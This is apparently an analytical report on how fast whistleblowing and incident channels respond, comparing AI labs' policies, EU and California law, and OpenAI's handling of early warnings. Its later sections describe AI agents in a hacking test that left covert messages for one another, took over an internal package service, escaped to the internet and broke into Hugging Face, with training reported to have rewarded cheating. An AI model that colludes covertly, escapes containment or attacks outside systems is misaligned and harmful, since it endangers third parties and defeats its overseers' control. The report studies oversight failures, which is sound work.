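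Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025) report in *Closing investigations* that the NHS trusts in their study with available figures each recorded between 8,000 and 19,000 incidents in 2022–23, or roughly 22 to 52 a day. Under national rules that NHS England phased out in 2023, a trust had 72 hours to decide whether an incident counted as serious, and 60 working days to finish most investigations of serious incidents. The researchers interviewed 49 staff and found that trusts often lacked the capacity to meet the rules' demands, and that staff concentrated on the deadlines. One member of a patient safety team said that an action "needs to be green as opposed to anything else", where green meant the task was complete.

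Most reports concern minor harm. The Canadian committee judged about 1% of all reports to be severe, and *Patient safety in prisons*, which analysed 3,652 reports from prison health care in England, found that 2% involved serious harm or death. Minor incidents are presumably much more common than deaths, so even a perfect reporting system would receive mostly minor reports, and these low percentages don't show that staff report the wrong things. Some minor reports would also be more useful than a report of a death, because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

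Minor reports take time to read, and serious ones may wait behind them. In AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation with Kaveh G Shojania MD*, Shojania, a patient safety researcher, says that even a serious incident can take weeks or months to reach the right person's desk, and by then its cause is very hard to work out. This is an experienced observer's impression, and he doesn't say how much of the delay comes from the volume of reports rather than the way hospitals pass them on.

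### How low use can lead to low capacity

In the earlier queue without priorities, a report takes 7 days on average. If half the reporters get tired of waiting and start messaging people they know instead, the handler receives 2 reports a week and the average time falls to about 2.3 days. The people who left have no particular reason to find out that the channel is now three times as fast.

Management then notices that she closes 2 reports a week when she could close 5. Since demand has fallen by half, it seems fair to give her other work for half her time. She can then close only 2.5 reports a week, and the average time rises to 14 days, twice what it was before anyone left the formal channel.

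This happens even though the handler is no busier. She still spends 80% of the time she has for reports working on them, but each report now takes her twice as many days, and so does each one ahead of it in the queue. To keep the average at 7 days, management would have had to leave her enough time to handle 3 reports a week. If the 14-day wait drives away half the remaining reporters and management halves her time again, the average will reach 28 days.

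The evidence for this loop is uneven. Naor's rule implies that a long wait drives people away, and *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) applies similar reasoning to patients who can't see the queue. But the same theory implies that people will stop leaving once the wait becomes tolerable. If staff in the example would accept a 5-day wait, the average would fall that far after only one in ten had left. Half would leave only if they were very impatient or believed the channel was slower than it is.

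In one real case, an employee at ACCA's hospital trust raised a concern anonymously, and the trust took it to its board. The investigation took so long that the employee thought the trust had ignored the concern and went to the regulator, which authorised an inspection. The trust could not easily correct the employee's mistake because it did not know who had raised the concern.

One case can't show how often this happens. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* offers a rough comparison, based on 65 comments from 52 health workers about shortcomings in how their employers processed reports. Of these, 19 were about reporting rarely leading to change, 12 about reporters hearing nothing back, 7 about blame or fear, and 6 about long processing times. Delay was therefore a less common complaint than futility. The respondents were describing faults in the system, not reasons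 for abandoning it, so these figures don't measure how many people stop using it.

The cut in capacity is an inference, but a plausible one, because managers can easily misread a fall in reports. Macrae points out that the numbers alone can't show whether safety has improved or staff have grown tired of reporting. Vandekerckhove, in *What are your whistleblowing blind spots?*, says that boards may insist on monitoring the number of reports but rarely know what a good number would be. Such a board might cut the handler's hours, but it might equally investigate why the reports had stopped.

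The loop also doesn't fit every slow channel. NAVEX's customers took longer to close cases in 2025 while receiving a record number of reports, so low use can't explain their delays. The same 14-day wait can occur because investigators have too much work or because they lost half their hours when nobody seemed to need them.

The engineering company ACCA describes may be an example of the loop running in reverse. After a series of bribery scandals in the mid-2000s, it increased its specialist compliance staff tenfold. At first, employees mainly used a web service to ask questions about the rules, but over time more of them raised concerns through the external hotline. More capacity may have made the hotline more attractive, but the company had also replaced its top management and created new channels, so the change can't be attributed to staffing alone. In most regions, employees later began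 to speak up more openly and directly, which suggests that a better formal channel doesn't have to draw people away from informal ones.

### Judging a channel by what is left in it

Suppose staff notice 100 problems in a year, 20 of them urgent. They take 18 of the urgent problems and 20 of the minor ones straight to someone they know. The formal channel receives the other 62, of which only 2 are urgent. A manager who reads all 62 will find that about 3% were urgent, although 20% of the problems staff noticed were. He may conclude that the channel mostly collects minor problems. This is true of the reports he received, but he can't infer from them what staff would have reported if they had trusted the channel to act quickly.

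In the British advice-line cases, designated channels received a larger share of third reports than of first ones. This selection effect can fill the channels with old disputes. By the time someone makes a third report, the evidence is older, and she may be angry with the managers who brushed her off, which makes her easier to dismiss as someone with a grudge.

Managers judge a reporting channel by the reports they receive through it. Interviewees at all four organisations ACCA studied said that at least half the concerns they received were not about wrongdoing. In a separate set of interviews the researchers used, managers who saw whistleblowing arrangements as just another procedure complained that staff used them to air grievances, and these managers distrusted the arrangements as a whole. Other managers were willing to look into concerns that came without obvious proof. At the four organisations,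 specialist staff sometimes found a breach of the rules behind a complaint that colleagues had passed on as a personnel matter.

Vandekerckhove, who was also a lead researcher on ACCA's study, cites similar figures from Griffith University in Australia. On average, 19% of reports were clearly about a breach of integrity, almost 34% were personal grievances and 47% were a mixture. The mixed reports were the most likely to be mishandled. A manager who has already decided that the hotline is for complainers probably won't carefully read a report that begins with a grievance and mentions a falsified safety test in its fourth paragraph.

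These figures measure what the channels contain, and the selection effect is an inferred explanation for it. Employees may have more grievances than evidence of wrongdoing, in which case the channels would contain plenty of grievances even if nobody bypassed them. To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare formal reports with the problems staff raised informally, which few organisations record.

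The manager with 62 reports can decide whether to keep the channel without settling that question. He needs to know what would have happened if nobody had received the 2 urgent reports, and the quality of the other 60 won't help him work that out.

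## What do AI labs' policies and the law promise about response times?

AI companies' policies rarely tell employees how long they will wait for a response to a report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and it gives only OpenAI any credit for promising to acknowledge a report within a week. However, OpenAI's deadlines apply to reports of misconduct, not to employees' concerns about what a model might do.

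### One policy, two procedures

OpenAI's January 2026 policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It defines misconduct as breaking a law or company policy, or endangering people at work, and an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples of safety concerns include unsafe model outputs, weak monitoring, and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Compliance accepts both kinds of report but handles them differently.

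| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days | No deadline |
| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Update to the reporter | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| Feedback at the end | The outcome, as far as privacy and the law allow | Notice that the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |
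| Later check for retaliation | 30–45 days after closure, for some types of case | None promised |
| Appeal | None promised | None promised |

The engineer who found the misbehaving agent would probably be in the right-hand column. OpenAI tells her that Compliance will help ensure "timely consideration", but doesn't say how long that is. It also says the review is not a formal investigation.

There is a reasonable case for treating safety concerns differently from misconduct reports. A misconduct investigator has a definite question to answer, whereas a safety concern may turn out to be a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and a deadline for settling it could produce a hasty answer. OpenAI could still promise to acknowledge a report and tell the sender who is reading it within two business days, without setting a deadline for a conclusion.

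Reporters also can't easily tell misconduct from a safety concern. An intentional violation of OpenAI's policies on safe AI development counts as misconduct, while plain noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is listed as an example of a safety concern. Suppose a team launches a model without a required test. The report should get an acknowledgement within two business days if someone skipped the test on purpose, but may have to wait until Compliance has time if the team forgot. An engineer who sees only that the test is missing can't know which happened, and she has some reason to word her report as an accusation if she wants a deadline for the acknowledgement.

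Contractors may wait even longer, because OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The two business days presumably start only when that employer passes the report on.

The check for retaliation comes late as well. If a case closes after 30 days, Compliance may contact the reporter 60 to 75 days after she first spoke up. According to the ECI research described earlier, most retaliation happens within three weeks of a report. The check could help someone who has already suffered retaliation, but it will rarely come in time to prevent it.

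### What the other companies disclose

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. When the first version appeared, AIWI pointed out that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handled other legal violations and misconduct under unpublished policies. Anthropic has since told the Future of Life Institute that it still has a separate internal policy for those.

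An update Anthropic released to staff in February 2026 added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible RSP violations. The informal option could suit an employee who is unsure whether she saw a breach, since she can ask someone whose job is to answer. The inquiries will help the next team only if someone records them. The institute gave the policy no points for deadlines or a right of appeal, so an Anthropic employee who reads it learns whom to tell but not when to expect a reply.

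Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published their full whistleblowing policies, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys. Google's public code of conduct names channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation, and covers employees and the extended workforce. Meta summarises its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy in its code of conduct but makes the full policy available only to personnel. xAI told the institute that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). That is a weak reason, since every company's policy applies mainly to its own workers, and people deciding whether to join xAI might want to read it first.

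| Company | Who may report | Which safety concerns | Who receives them | Deadlines | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (published policy) | Staff and contractors; former staff under EU terms | Any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line | None for safety concerns | None promised |
| Anthropic (published policy, RSP only) | Current and former staff, contractors and others | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Several channels, including an anonymous one | None published | None published |
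| Google DeepMind (mostly survey answers) | Current and former staff, contractors and others | Breaches of its safety framework, and wider concerns such as loss of control | Apparently board members, an ethics officer, legal or HR, among others | Apparently 7, 30 and 90 days | Apparently escalation if deadlines pass |
| Meta (mostly survey answers) | Current and former staff, contractors and others | Breaches of its safety framework, and wider concerns such as loss of control | Under a planned AI protocol, a governance team and two AI executives | None disclosed | None disclosed |
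| xAI (survey answers) | Employees | Only violations of laws and regulations | Legal, HR or a manager | None | None disclosed |

The entries for Google are uncertain because the sources appear to conflict. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, one company chose the most generous option for timelines, which promises acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90, with the right to go to company leaders or regulators if the company misses a deadline. The answer appears to be Google DeepMind's, and the company reported no changes in 2026. But the 2026 index gives Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months. The graders may have been unwilling to accept an answer without supporting evidence. Google has not published the rules, so only its employees can check whether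 the answer is accurate.

xAI's narrow scope could matter more than its lack of deadlines. An agent that finds a way onto the internet may not break any law or regulation, so an xAI engineer might have no formal channel for reporting it, fast or slow. Meta's planned protocol is broader. It would cover breaches of the company's AI safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from catastrophic risk, and it would accept anonymous reports. All of these reports would end up with the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Those people can presumably act quickly, but an employee whose concern is about one of them may prefer a different recipient.

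The other four companies disclose less. Alibaba's code of ethics directs reports to a compliance officer, and Mistral mentions a formal policy and an anonymous channel without publishing the policy. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions about whistleblowing.

None of the nine companies publishes how many reports it receives or how long it takes to deal with them. All nine scored 0 for measuring whether their systems work, but a zero may mean only that the graders found no information, so some companies may keep such figures privately. Publication is possible, since the institute names Microsoft (whose policy it did not grade), Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that publish whistleblowing statistics every year. Company-wide totals would tell an AI researcher little about the wait for a safety concern, though, because complaints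 about expenses and harassment would probably far outnumber reports about models.

Without such figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it meets its two-day target. Its own staff may not know either, in which case they have to judge the wait by anecdote, as people do with any queue they can't see.

### What the outside grades measure

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Like AIWI, it campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, so it isn't a neutral judge of those that keep their policies private. AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign has more than 35 signatories, and its web page rates companies on transparency alone, not on how well their reporting systems protect anyone.

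The institute also scores the quality of each policy on 29 points in five groups. It drew these points mainly from an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU Whistleblower Directive. Four of the points relate most directly to response times and to what a reporter can do about a poor answer.

| Points out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
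|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement within 7 days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within 3 months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right of appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average, all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

OpenAI earned its two 10s with the misconduct procedure. The procedure for safety concerns seems more relevant to an index about AI safety. If the graders had scored that one instead, both 10s would have been zeros, and OpenAI's average would have fallen from 5.4 to about 4.6, slightly below Meta's. This estimate gives the five groups equal weight, which fits the published averages.

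Under the same formula, the two deadlines together make up only 8% of a company's score. Anthropic can therefore come first overall with no deadlines, helped by full marks for its provisions specific to AI safety. Someone choosing between employers by the average would learn almost nothing about how long she might wait for a response.

At least one grade looks wrong. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy lets Compliance exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. AIWI had already listed this as a strength of OpenAI's 2024 policy. Google's average also deserves less weight than OpenAI's, because the graders relied largely on Google's own description of rules they could not read.

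AIWI's January 2026 assessment of OpenAI's policy is more detailed but preliminary. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the previous version, a three-page document that gave the company full discretion over feedback to reporters. It judged that the new 13-page version significantly or partially addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. It counted the new deadlines as a major improvement but did not note that they appear only in the misconduct procedure. It criticised the policy for offering no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

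The two assessments are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. AIWI used the institute's data to cross-check companies' claims. Vandekerckhove, whose research on British whistleblowers appears earlier, was one of AIWI's expert reviewers and also led the work on the ISO standard that the institute drew on.

AIWI advises employees to consult a lawyer before they escalate a high-stakes concern, partly because reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It infers this from a finding by Kohn et al. that, when companies face retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, more than nine in ten involve someone who reported internally. That figure doesn't support the inference on its own. In the British cases, 91% of people first reported inside the organisation. If American workers behave similarly, internal reporters would make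 up about 90% of retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

AIWI has a better argument in a Supreme Court decision, *Digital Realty*. The court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, does not protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they have reported only to their employer and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee may well need a lawyer to tell her which protections apply, and getting that advice takes time before any deadline starts to run. If the harm is five days away on average, as in the earlier example, and she spends three days finding and consulting a lawyer, there is about a 45% chance that the harm will occur before she reports anything.

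### The limits the law sets

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937), an organisation must acknowledge an internal report within seven days of receiving it. It must then give the reporter feedback within a reasonable time, and no later than three months after the acknowledgement. The longest lawful wait for feedback is therefore about 99 days. Feedback means telling the reporter what action the organisation has taken or plans to take, and why. The organisation need not have fixed the problem or finished investigating by then. A public authority that receives a report also has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

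Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects people who report actual or reasonably suspected breaches of the law, but not every safety concern is a breach. The duty to run an internal channel falls mainly on organisations with at least 50 workers in the EU. OpenAI's policy has a separate EU appendix for countries where it has 50 or more employees. An engineer in San Francisco who reports a concern to a compliance team there probably can't rely on the European deadlines.

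According to OpenAI's EU appendix, the directive may protect someone who goes public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An employee who thinks a model could cause serious harm this week therefore doesn't have to wait three months first. But going public early puts her at more personal risk, because she has to judge for herself whether the danger meets the legal test, and she may lose her protection if a court later decides her belief was unreasonable.

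California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to provide an internal process for anonymous reports. The developer must update the reporter monthly on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

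SB 53 sets no deadline for acknowledging a report, and its reporting process is only for employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The process covers violations of the act and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, which the act defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an engineer who works on training infrastructure finds an agent leaving notes for other agents, both the engineer's job and the concern could fall outside the process. AIWI credits OpenAI with not restricting its anonymous channel to the employees the act covers.

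OpenAI's policy also doesn't expressly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors, according to AIWI. It commits only to an update within 30 days in misconduct cases and to notice at the end. The legal duties apply whether or not the policy repeats them, and OpenAI may well be fulfilling them. But an employee who has read only the policy won't know that she is entitled to a second update, and may take a second month without news as proof that nobody is working on her report.

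According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Illinois's SB 315 contains matching provisions, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages companies to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year and to publish it, but this measure concerns awareness of the policy, not response times.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it had not become law when AIWI published its assessment in January 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. The bill would bar employers from retaliating against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. This would close a gap for workers outside California, whose safety concerns existing whistleblower laws may not cover. As introduced, though,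 the bill sets no deadline for answering a report, so while it might encourage staff who fear retaliation to come forward, it would not help those who expect a slow reply.

Federal law could also remove the existing deadlines. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order that December aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court displaces it. Congress does not appear to have done so by early October 2026. If Congress displaced SB 53 without replacing its monthly updates, most American AI workers would have no deadline to cite, because their employers have published none.

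### Three months and a training run

Three months is a sensible limit for most misconduct cases. The investigator is usually establishing what somebody has already done, and the accused needs time to respond. Disciplining a manager in July instead of May rarely changes how much harm he did, unless he is still doing it.

A training run is different because the harm may not have happened yet. The table uses the model from the earlier section to give a rough estimate of the chance that the harm still has not happened when each time limit expires.

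| Time limit | Harm 5 days away on average | Harm 100 days away on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days (OpenAI's acknowledgement, misconduct) | 67% | 98% |
| 7 days (EU acknowledgement) | 25% | 93% |
| 30 days (OpenAI's update, and roughly California's) | 0.2% | 74% |
| 99 days (latest EU feedback) | Almost 0% | 37% |

The first two rows make the formal channel look better than it is, because an acknowledgement shows only that a report has arrived, not that anyone has acted on it. For the engineer facing a danger that is 5 days away on average, a channel that took as long as the law allows would be almost useless.

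The EU limit is too long even for fairly distant dangers. If the harm were 100 days away on average, a formal response after 99 days would be worth about 31 to the engineer on the earlier scale, while a message to the senior researcher would be worth 39. She would prefer the formal channel only if the danger were more than about four months away on average.

Suppose that a member of the team that noticed OpenAI's agents misbehaving around 26 May 2026 had filed a report that day. The misconduct procedure would have required an acknowledgement by 28 May and an update by 25 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The EU limits would have allowed the company to wait until 2 September to give feedback, seven weeks after the break-in was over. The procedure for AI safety concerns, which would probably have applied, sets no deadlines. An update on 25 June would not necessarily have prevented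 the break-in, but it would have required someone to look at the report beforehand.

Labs can also make launch decisions in less time than these limits allow for a response. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, two companies reported the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release, and both chose "more than two weeks" over "more than three". An employee who reported a problem at the start of such a test could wait a third to a half of the test period for an acknowledgement that met the European deadline. The danger may also begin well before launch. OpenAI told the institute that its outside safety tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

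These limits are maximums, and a good compliance office will often respond sooner. The large American firms that Soltes tested took less than five days on average to send a first reply, though no law required it. But a limit affects how an organisation allocates its staff. In the English hospital trusts described earlier, investigators concentrated on the deadlines they had to meet. A compliance team with three months to respond can meet its legal obligations without having anyone on call at weekends.

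A company can set much shorter limits when it treats a problem as operational. The escalation protocol OpenAI adopted after the July break-in works in minutes, but its January policy sets no comparable limit for concerns employees submit to Compliance.

California's SB 53 sets deadlines for AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities, not to employees. A developer that discovers an incident has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An early warning about an AI agent behaving oddly would rarely qualify, because most of the definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm. Even when one does, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the act doesn't specify whether an unread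 report on the company's own hotline counts as discovery.

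## Why did early warnings at OpenAI not prevent the Hugging Face attack?

Staff at OpenAI noticed in late May 2026, and again in late June, that AI agents were leaving one another messages when they should have been working separately. In early July, OpenAI repaired the damage the agents had done to its own systems and restarted its tests, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the messages. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The case shows a failure to pass on warnings, but it doesn't prove that anyone deliberately bypassed a formal channel, because OpenAI has not explained why the May observation went no further.

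The break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, then got into other companies' systems.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

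| Date | Who knew | How they found out | Who could have acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | They saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | On-call responders | A security monitoring tool raised an alert | The responders, or whoever took their advice | They advised that the test need not stop |
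| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | An alert after the package service failed | The incident leaders | They took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Whoever approved the restart | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 19 July | Security responders | A second type of security alert | The responders | They began stopping the test |

### What each group knew

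On 12 May, an agent left the first message on the board because its task depended on a file it couldn't reach. The message read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Anyone who came across such notes might have found them more funny than alarming. The internet access could have looked like a wrong setting, since OpenAI allowed limited access in some training runs and none in others.

That is a guess about how things looked at the time. OpenAI hasn't said which team it was, how the team interpreted the activity or whom the team told. The team may have bypassed the formal channel, filed a ticket that somebody then closed, or changed a setting and carried on.

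The responders on 27 June traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI writes that the responders "advised" that there was no need to stop, which suggests that someone else had the final say, but it doesn't name that person. The agents had gained administrator access to the service on the evening of 26 June. Responders seem to have found evidence of this only on 5 July, after so much agent activity that the service had stopped working.

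The response on 5 July was quick and fairly thorough as a repair. Staff took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's developer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders didn't know the board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had built a new board.

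A new board appeared so soon partly because the problem was no longer confined to the package service. The model behind most of the break-in had been in training while the first board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to this model, and that training had rewarded some forms of cheating. Rebuilding the service closed particular holes but did not change the model's learned behaviour. Anyone who had connected the May observation with the July outage would have had reason to ask whether repairing the service was enough.

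Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, while following up an internal alert from the day before. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both accounts can be true, because the internal alert came six days after the break-in ended.

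OpenAI's leaders had two chances to hear about the message board before 5 July, once from the May team and once from the June responders. If each group independently had a 70% chance of getting the news to them, both would have failed only 9% of the time. If each had a 20% chance, both would have failed 64% of the time. The double failure therefore suggests a company where such news seldom reached the leaders, more than it suggests one person's lapse. The evidence is weaker than the arithmetic implies, though, because outsiders are much more likely to hear about cases in which every warning failed than cases in which the first one worked.

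### Was there no category for it?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign is a different failure from not acting on it. The leaders on 5 July didn't know a fact that others in the company knew, whereas the responders on 27 June knew it and decided it didn't justify stopping.

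The best explanation for the 5 July failure is that staff had no suitable category for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says that recognising this kind of behaviour can take expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour). A security engineer who knows how to handle a stolen administrator account may have no procedure for agents that have started to cooperate without permission. The July response fits this explanation well, since staff dealt with everything that resembled an ordinary intrusion and restarted the tests although no one in charge had considered the rest.

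A later incident, in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages, raised a similar problem outside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but neither category quite describes what happened. Reuters reported, however, that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing, so better internal sorting would not have been enough to get the incident disclosed.

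The missing category is also a poor explanation for what happened on 27 June. The monitoring tool raised an alert, and people investigated it and correctly identified what the agents were doing. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and stopping a test did not require a new category.

### Was it a triage error?

The advice on 27 June was plainly wrong in hindsight, and OpenAI nearly admits it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

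It is harder to say whether the advice was unreasonable at the time, because OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasoning. The alert was for a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network respond. Hackers do this routinely, and agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so tracing the sweep to ExploitGym gave the responders what looked like an innocent explanation. But it didn't show that the activity was confined to the test.

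The responders may also not have known that the May team had seen the same behaviour during training, where hacking was not the task; there is no indication that they did. Two sightings a month apart, in different kinds of run, would have undermined this explanation by suggesting that the cause was in the models or the package service, not in ExploitGym. NASA's managers were in a similar position when requests for photographs of Columbia reached them separately.

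Pausing the test unnecessarily would also have cost far less than failing to prevent a break-in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a day's pause would have cost $100,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that a break-in at another company costs $50 million. Pausing for a day to check is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of preventing the break-in. An on-call engineer may not see it that way, because her colleagues will notice the delay but not the break-in it prevented. This weighs on her more when her managers badly want the tests finished.

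### Was it pressure to release?

There is good evidence that some OpenAI staff felt this pressure, but none that links it directly to the decisions of 27 June or 7 July. It comes mainly from New York Times reporting that appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the break-in, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

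Their concern was well founded. OpenAI had AI systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on the July tests. OpenAI has since said that the current version of this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is the clearest human warning on record from before the break-in, and the employees gave it informally, by writing straight to executives. The Times doesn't report whether they also filed anything with Compliance. Speed wasn't the obstacle, because they reached people who could act, and those people refused. A faster channel to the same executives would probably have produced the same refusal sooner.

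The employees spoke anonymously, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Times reporters had seen the messages. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also acknowledged a need to move faster on security.

Release pressure fits some parts of the timeline better than others. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the break-in, so no launch date depended on it. But OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a long halt could delay other products. Haste could explain the restart on 7 July, two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, but so could a sincere belief that the problem had been fixed.

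David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, blames the company's culture more broadly. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises an essay he wrote for The Atlantic after leaving. He argues that OpenAI fixes safety problems only once they emerge, and says things moved too fast inside the company for him to change its thinking. His account is consistent with staff seeing an odd message board in May and waiting to see whether it caused trouble, but it doesn't establish that anyone did so.

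### Did anyone expect the channel to be too slow?

Nobody involved has said publicly that they avoided a formal channel because they expected a slow answer. The closest statement is a complaint by two employees in the Times report that the company brushed aside staff's questions about safety "or acted on [them] too slowly". The complaint combines futility and delay, much as the surveys of misconduct do, and it is about how managers handled questions that staff had already asked.

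An outsider did run into a slow formal channel at OpenAI. In September, Patrick Wardle and his colleagues at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. They submitted it to OpenAI's official programme for rewarding bug reports, where it stalled. Wardle then contacted friends at the company and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. They all responded readily, and the report reached the right engineers. It would be sensible for anyone who heard this to contact people they knew at the company first. But Wardle isn't an employee, the programme isn't the one staff use for safety concerns, and this happened after the break-in.

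Slowness is also a weak excuse for not filing a report in May. The agents didn't breach Hugging Face until 46 days after the team's observation, so even the slow compliance process described earlier could have been fast enough if whoever handled the report had understood it. But the team couldn't have known how much time there was, and people choose a route based on the delay and danger they expect.

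The question of why staff bypass formal channels hardly applies to the responders of 27 June, because they were the formal channel. They responded to the alert with two weeks left before the attack.

### Did other companies lose warnings in the same way?

According to the Times, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced systems escaped test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. None of them appears to have published a comparable account of which employees noticed what, and when, so it is impossible to say whether their staff saw early signs that led to no action or whether there were no signs.

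Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI because its security was very bad and its training practices were sloppy. He added that other AI companies were not much better. He has long criticised OpenAI's safety record, and he was talking about security in general. OpenAI also looks worse because it has disclosed more about its failure than the others have.

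### What has OpenAI changed?

In August, OpenAI announced that it would add a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The protocol would cover behaviour such as trying to bypass a security boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. The company said most of it was still to be done.

| Planned change | When it might have helped | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
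| Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate | 26 May, since the agents' behaviour matches two of the listed triggers | How severe an apparently harmless case would count as |
| Triage and escalation of what employees notice, as well as what monitors detect | 26 May | How long an employee would wait |
| A list of teams that must join the response | 5 July, if alignment staff had explained the message board | Whether they would join before the cause was known |
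| Named people who can pause a run or approve a restart | 27 June and 7 July | Who they are |
| Automatic termination if paged staff don't respond | On none of these dates, because staff responded to the alerts | Whether the shutdown would work |

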